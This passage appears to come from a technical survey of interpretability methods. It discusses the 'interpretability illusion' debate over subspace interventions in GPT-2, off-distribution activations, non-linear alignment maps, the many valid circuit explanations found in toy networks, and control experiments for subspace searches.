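They recommend searching the residual stream instead. After layer 8 of GPT-2, they found no direction that every later component ignores. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a direction that matters for other tasks may be irrelevant to the one under study. The three-coordinate example already edits the whole activation, so using a complete cut doesn't prevent the problem by itself.

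### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they think these results reflect how a network distributes information. They also consider the evidence weak. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right, so they interpret a swap that flips only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find the variable.

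They also object to the preference measure. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers it to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal. Three components that each removed half of the preference would together change the answer.

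Wu and colleagues point out that each direction in the facts experiment was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to return the source's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts. This objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used held-out prompts.

Wu and colleagues' main technical argument uses a toy network from the 2023 paper. An input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. In the 2023 paper, h₃ is the faithful direction and (1, 1, 0)/√2 is the misleading one. Wu and colleagues calculate that the component of h₃ that the network uses keeps only 20% of the effect of a swap, so the faithful direction would also count as an illusion.

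This figure assumes that component keeps its reduced length of about 0.45. A swap along its line uses a unit vector, which restores the full effect. The same is true of the misleading direction, because the toy network has one output and reads only one direction, so the readable component of every vector lies along the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network with either calculation. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output weights can read up to 768 directions.

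The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, swaps in the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70% of answers, and swaps in the MLP flipped about 4%. The groups disagree about what the MLP result means. The MLP could contain two position signals that normally cancel, with the swap changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out but think it unlikely. Their best evidence is the experiment with random weights, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

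*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that the dispute depends on what an explanation is for. A direction that reliably changes the answer is useful for controlling the model, even if the model doesn't normally use it. But whether the model normally uses it matters for a claim about how the model reaches its own answers.

### Activations that never occur

In the three-coordinate example, retention gives h₃ a value it never has in normal operation. Grant and colleagues show that interventions often produce such activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains the result of every such swap.

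They then measured the effect in language models for three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping subspaces found by Boundless DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to match another. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

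Some of these departures are harmless. Suppose two coordinates rise and fall together, but the later layers use only the sign of the second. Swapping the second coordinate can produce a pair of values that never occurs naturally, but the later layers still produce the right output in their usual way. Changes in the behavioural null-space, which leave the output the same at every activation considered, are also harmless to many claims.

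But a change that does not undermine one claim can still undermine another. In the network that computes h₁ + 2h₃, retention changes the activation by (−s, −s/2, s/2). This change is in the null-space of the score, so the score stays the same at every activation. The change does not undermine the claim that the line is sufficient, but the score does not show that the signal now arrives through h₃ instead of h₁.

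Grant and colleagues also constructed a small network in which adding the average difference between classes A and B changes the network's answer from B to A. For one kind of B input, the new answer comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class. A researcher who checked only the answer would think that the edit had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising A.

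The same edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the network normally gives the answer C only when the context value is above 1.25. After the edit, it gives that answer whenever the value is above 0.75. Tests in contexts below 0.75 would miss this change, and nobody can test every context.

### How far retention moves an activation

Their measurements don't cover retention, which usually changes far more of the activation than a swap does. Suppose 4,096 coordinates vary independently with a variance of 1. A typical activation lies about 64 units from the average. Retaining only a plane moves it almost that far and leaves it about 1.4 units from the average, where natural activations almost never occur. Swapping the plane's contents moves the activation by about 2 units and leaves it about as far from the average as before.

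Variance is spread much less evenly in real activations. In Qwen3-8B, a single coordinate carries nearly all of it, and Kean and Boix-Adsera's late-layer logic subspaces barely overlap with that coordinate. Keeping only one of these subspaces therefore removes almost all of the variance and makes the activations at every token position identical except for one or two numbers.

The later layers still give the right answer after such a large edit, but the edit also removes any competing signals, so the retained signal may decide the answer even if it has little influence in the intact network. A researcher could test this by swapping the components in this subspace between a valid and an invalid argument while leaving the rest of each activation in place. If the answer flips, the signal in the subspace can outweigh the rest of the activation.

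### Keeping swaps close to natural activations

To reduce these departures, Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent loss to DAS. If a swap should produce an activation with a certain combination of variable values, they average natural activations that have those values and use the result, h_CL, as a target. For an edited activation ĥ, the added loss is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A weight ε controls how much this term counts relative to the usual loss on answers. They tested it with Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model. At small values of ε, swaps remained as accurate as before, while the edited activations moved closer to the natural ones.

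A second version applies the loss only within the subspaces for the variables and doesn't use the answers. On simulated activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, it reduced the earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. Swap accuracy was above 99% with either loss.

It also helped the learned directions transfer to new classes. They trained on either a tightly or a widely spaced group of classes and tested on the other group. Across 30 training runs, the distance from natural activations accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. The result comes from simulated data, and they caution that a smaller distance doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway.

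The loss is hard to apply to retention. If the target for a retained activation is the input's own activation, the natural choice, then the average squared distance between the two is the variance that retention discards. Minimising this distance would push the search towards the top principal components, whether or not they matter to the behaviour. Restricting the loss to the subspace would make it useless, because retention leaves that part of the activation unchanged.

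### When the map can take any form

So far, every subspace in this section has been linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the map between a network and a proposed algorithm be any reversible function. They prove that, under a few further assumptions, any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.

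The map can then work roughly like a lookup table. It can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variables, and, after a swap, output an activation that makes the later layers produce the required answer. Because the map does the computing, the test provides almost no information about the network.

The theorem only establishes that such a map exists, but their experiments show that gradient descent can find maps that come close. They used reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task about repeated names and an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even in models with random weights. The maps also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

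The same happened in small networks that judge whether two pairs of objects match. Accuracy fell sharply by the third layer with linear maps, as in the original DAS experiments, but was almost perfect at every layer with the more flexible maps. The most flexible map still scored above 80% in an untrained network. A researcher using such maps couldn't tell where the network represents the variable, or even whether the network has learned it.

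Restricting the map to a rotation limits this freedom, because the same linear rule applies to every activation and the map can't store a separate answer for each one. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability at the task during training. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also supply part of the answer. Using a rotation also means assuming that the network encodes the variable linearly, along directions perpendicular to those it uses for everything else.

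Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss real structure, unrestricted maps can find structure anywhere, and researchers have no agreed way to choose a level of complexity in between. The smallest sufficient dimension depends on the same choice. If a researcher could compress the activation with any function and expand it with any other, a single real number would be enough for any finite set of inputs. The size of a minimal subspace is informative only because retention is limited to projections.

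### Many explanations for one network

Linear maps and strict tests still don't guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studies networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. One network computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The search found 85 circuits that reproduced this network's answers perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. A second search, which started from two proposed algorithms, found 159 ways to match them to groups of neurons so that every swap gave the predicted answer, and each algorithm had at least one such match.

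The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median found by starting with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one match between an algorithm and the neurons. These searches covered groups of neurons, so allowing rotated subspaces could only add candidates.

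Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. Large language models learn many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than these toy networks, but nobody can check by listing every candidate explanation. The problem also occurs in tasks other than exclusive-or. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

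Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that claims should be no stronger than this kind of evidence allows. If an intervention on a model's activations changes how often the model refuses requests, this shows that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* mechanism for refusal. They recommend stating which alternatives the evidence can't distinguish. For a minimal subspace, that would mean describing the range of subspaces that pass, as well as the one the search happened to return.

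### Controls

If the same search succeeds in a network with random weights, its success comes from the search itself rather than from anything the network learned. In a retention test, an untrained network may give nearly the same output for every prompt, in which case even a subspace of rank zero would reproduce it. A better control is to train the subspace to produce the correct answers and check whether it can. Randomising a single component, as in the GPT-2 experiment, tests whether an effect depends on what that component learned.

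If random subspaces of equal rank also pass the test, the particular directions don't matter. Comparing against random subspaces is a weak control at low ranks. A random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains on average only 0.05% of the squared length of any given direction, so almost any trained plane will beat it. Random planes drawn from the leading principal components, or planes that keep as much variance as the trained one, are harder to beat. None of these comparisons rules out a dormant pathway, because a random subspace is unlikely to contain the right mixture of directions.

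A researcher can shuffle the labels, giving each training prompt the target output of another, and repeat the search. If the new subspace still fits its training data, the search is flexible enough to memorise. Sutter and colleagues note that complex probes raised the same problem. This control, too, can miss a dormant pathway, because the pathway depends on a real correlation between the activations and the answer. Shuffling destroys that correlation, so the search can fail on shuffled labels and still find a dormant pathway with the correct ones.

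Testing on new input distributions can expose a lookup table, which tends to fail on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps had low accuracy on names that hadn't appeared in training. But the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP passed a test with new names and templates. New inputs expose a dormant pathway only if they separate the signal the network uses from the one it ignores. In the three-coordinate example, an input with the activation (1, −1, 0) would separate them. The correct output is 1, but keeping only the component along (0, 1, 1)/√2 gives (0, −1/2, −1/2) and an output of −1.

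**Distance from natural activations.** One can check directly whether the later layers read any direction whose value the edit has pushed outside its normal range, as happens with h₃. Grant and colleagues suggest looking for hidden units that become active only after an edit. Retention almost always makes the activation at the edited layer unusual, so the layers after it are more informative. If the same units become active there as in the intact run, the signal is probably taking its usual route. If different units produce the right answer, the subspace is sufficient for the behaviour but does not explain how the network normally produces it.
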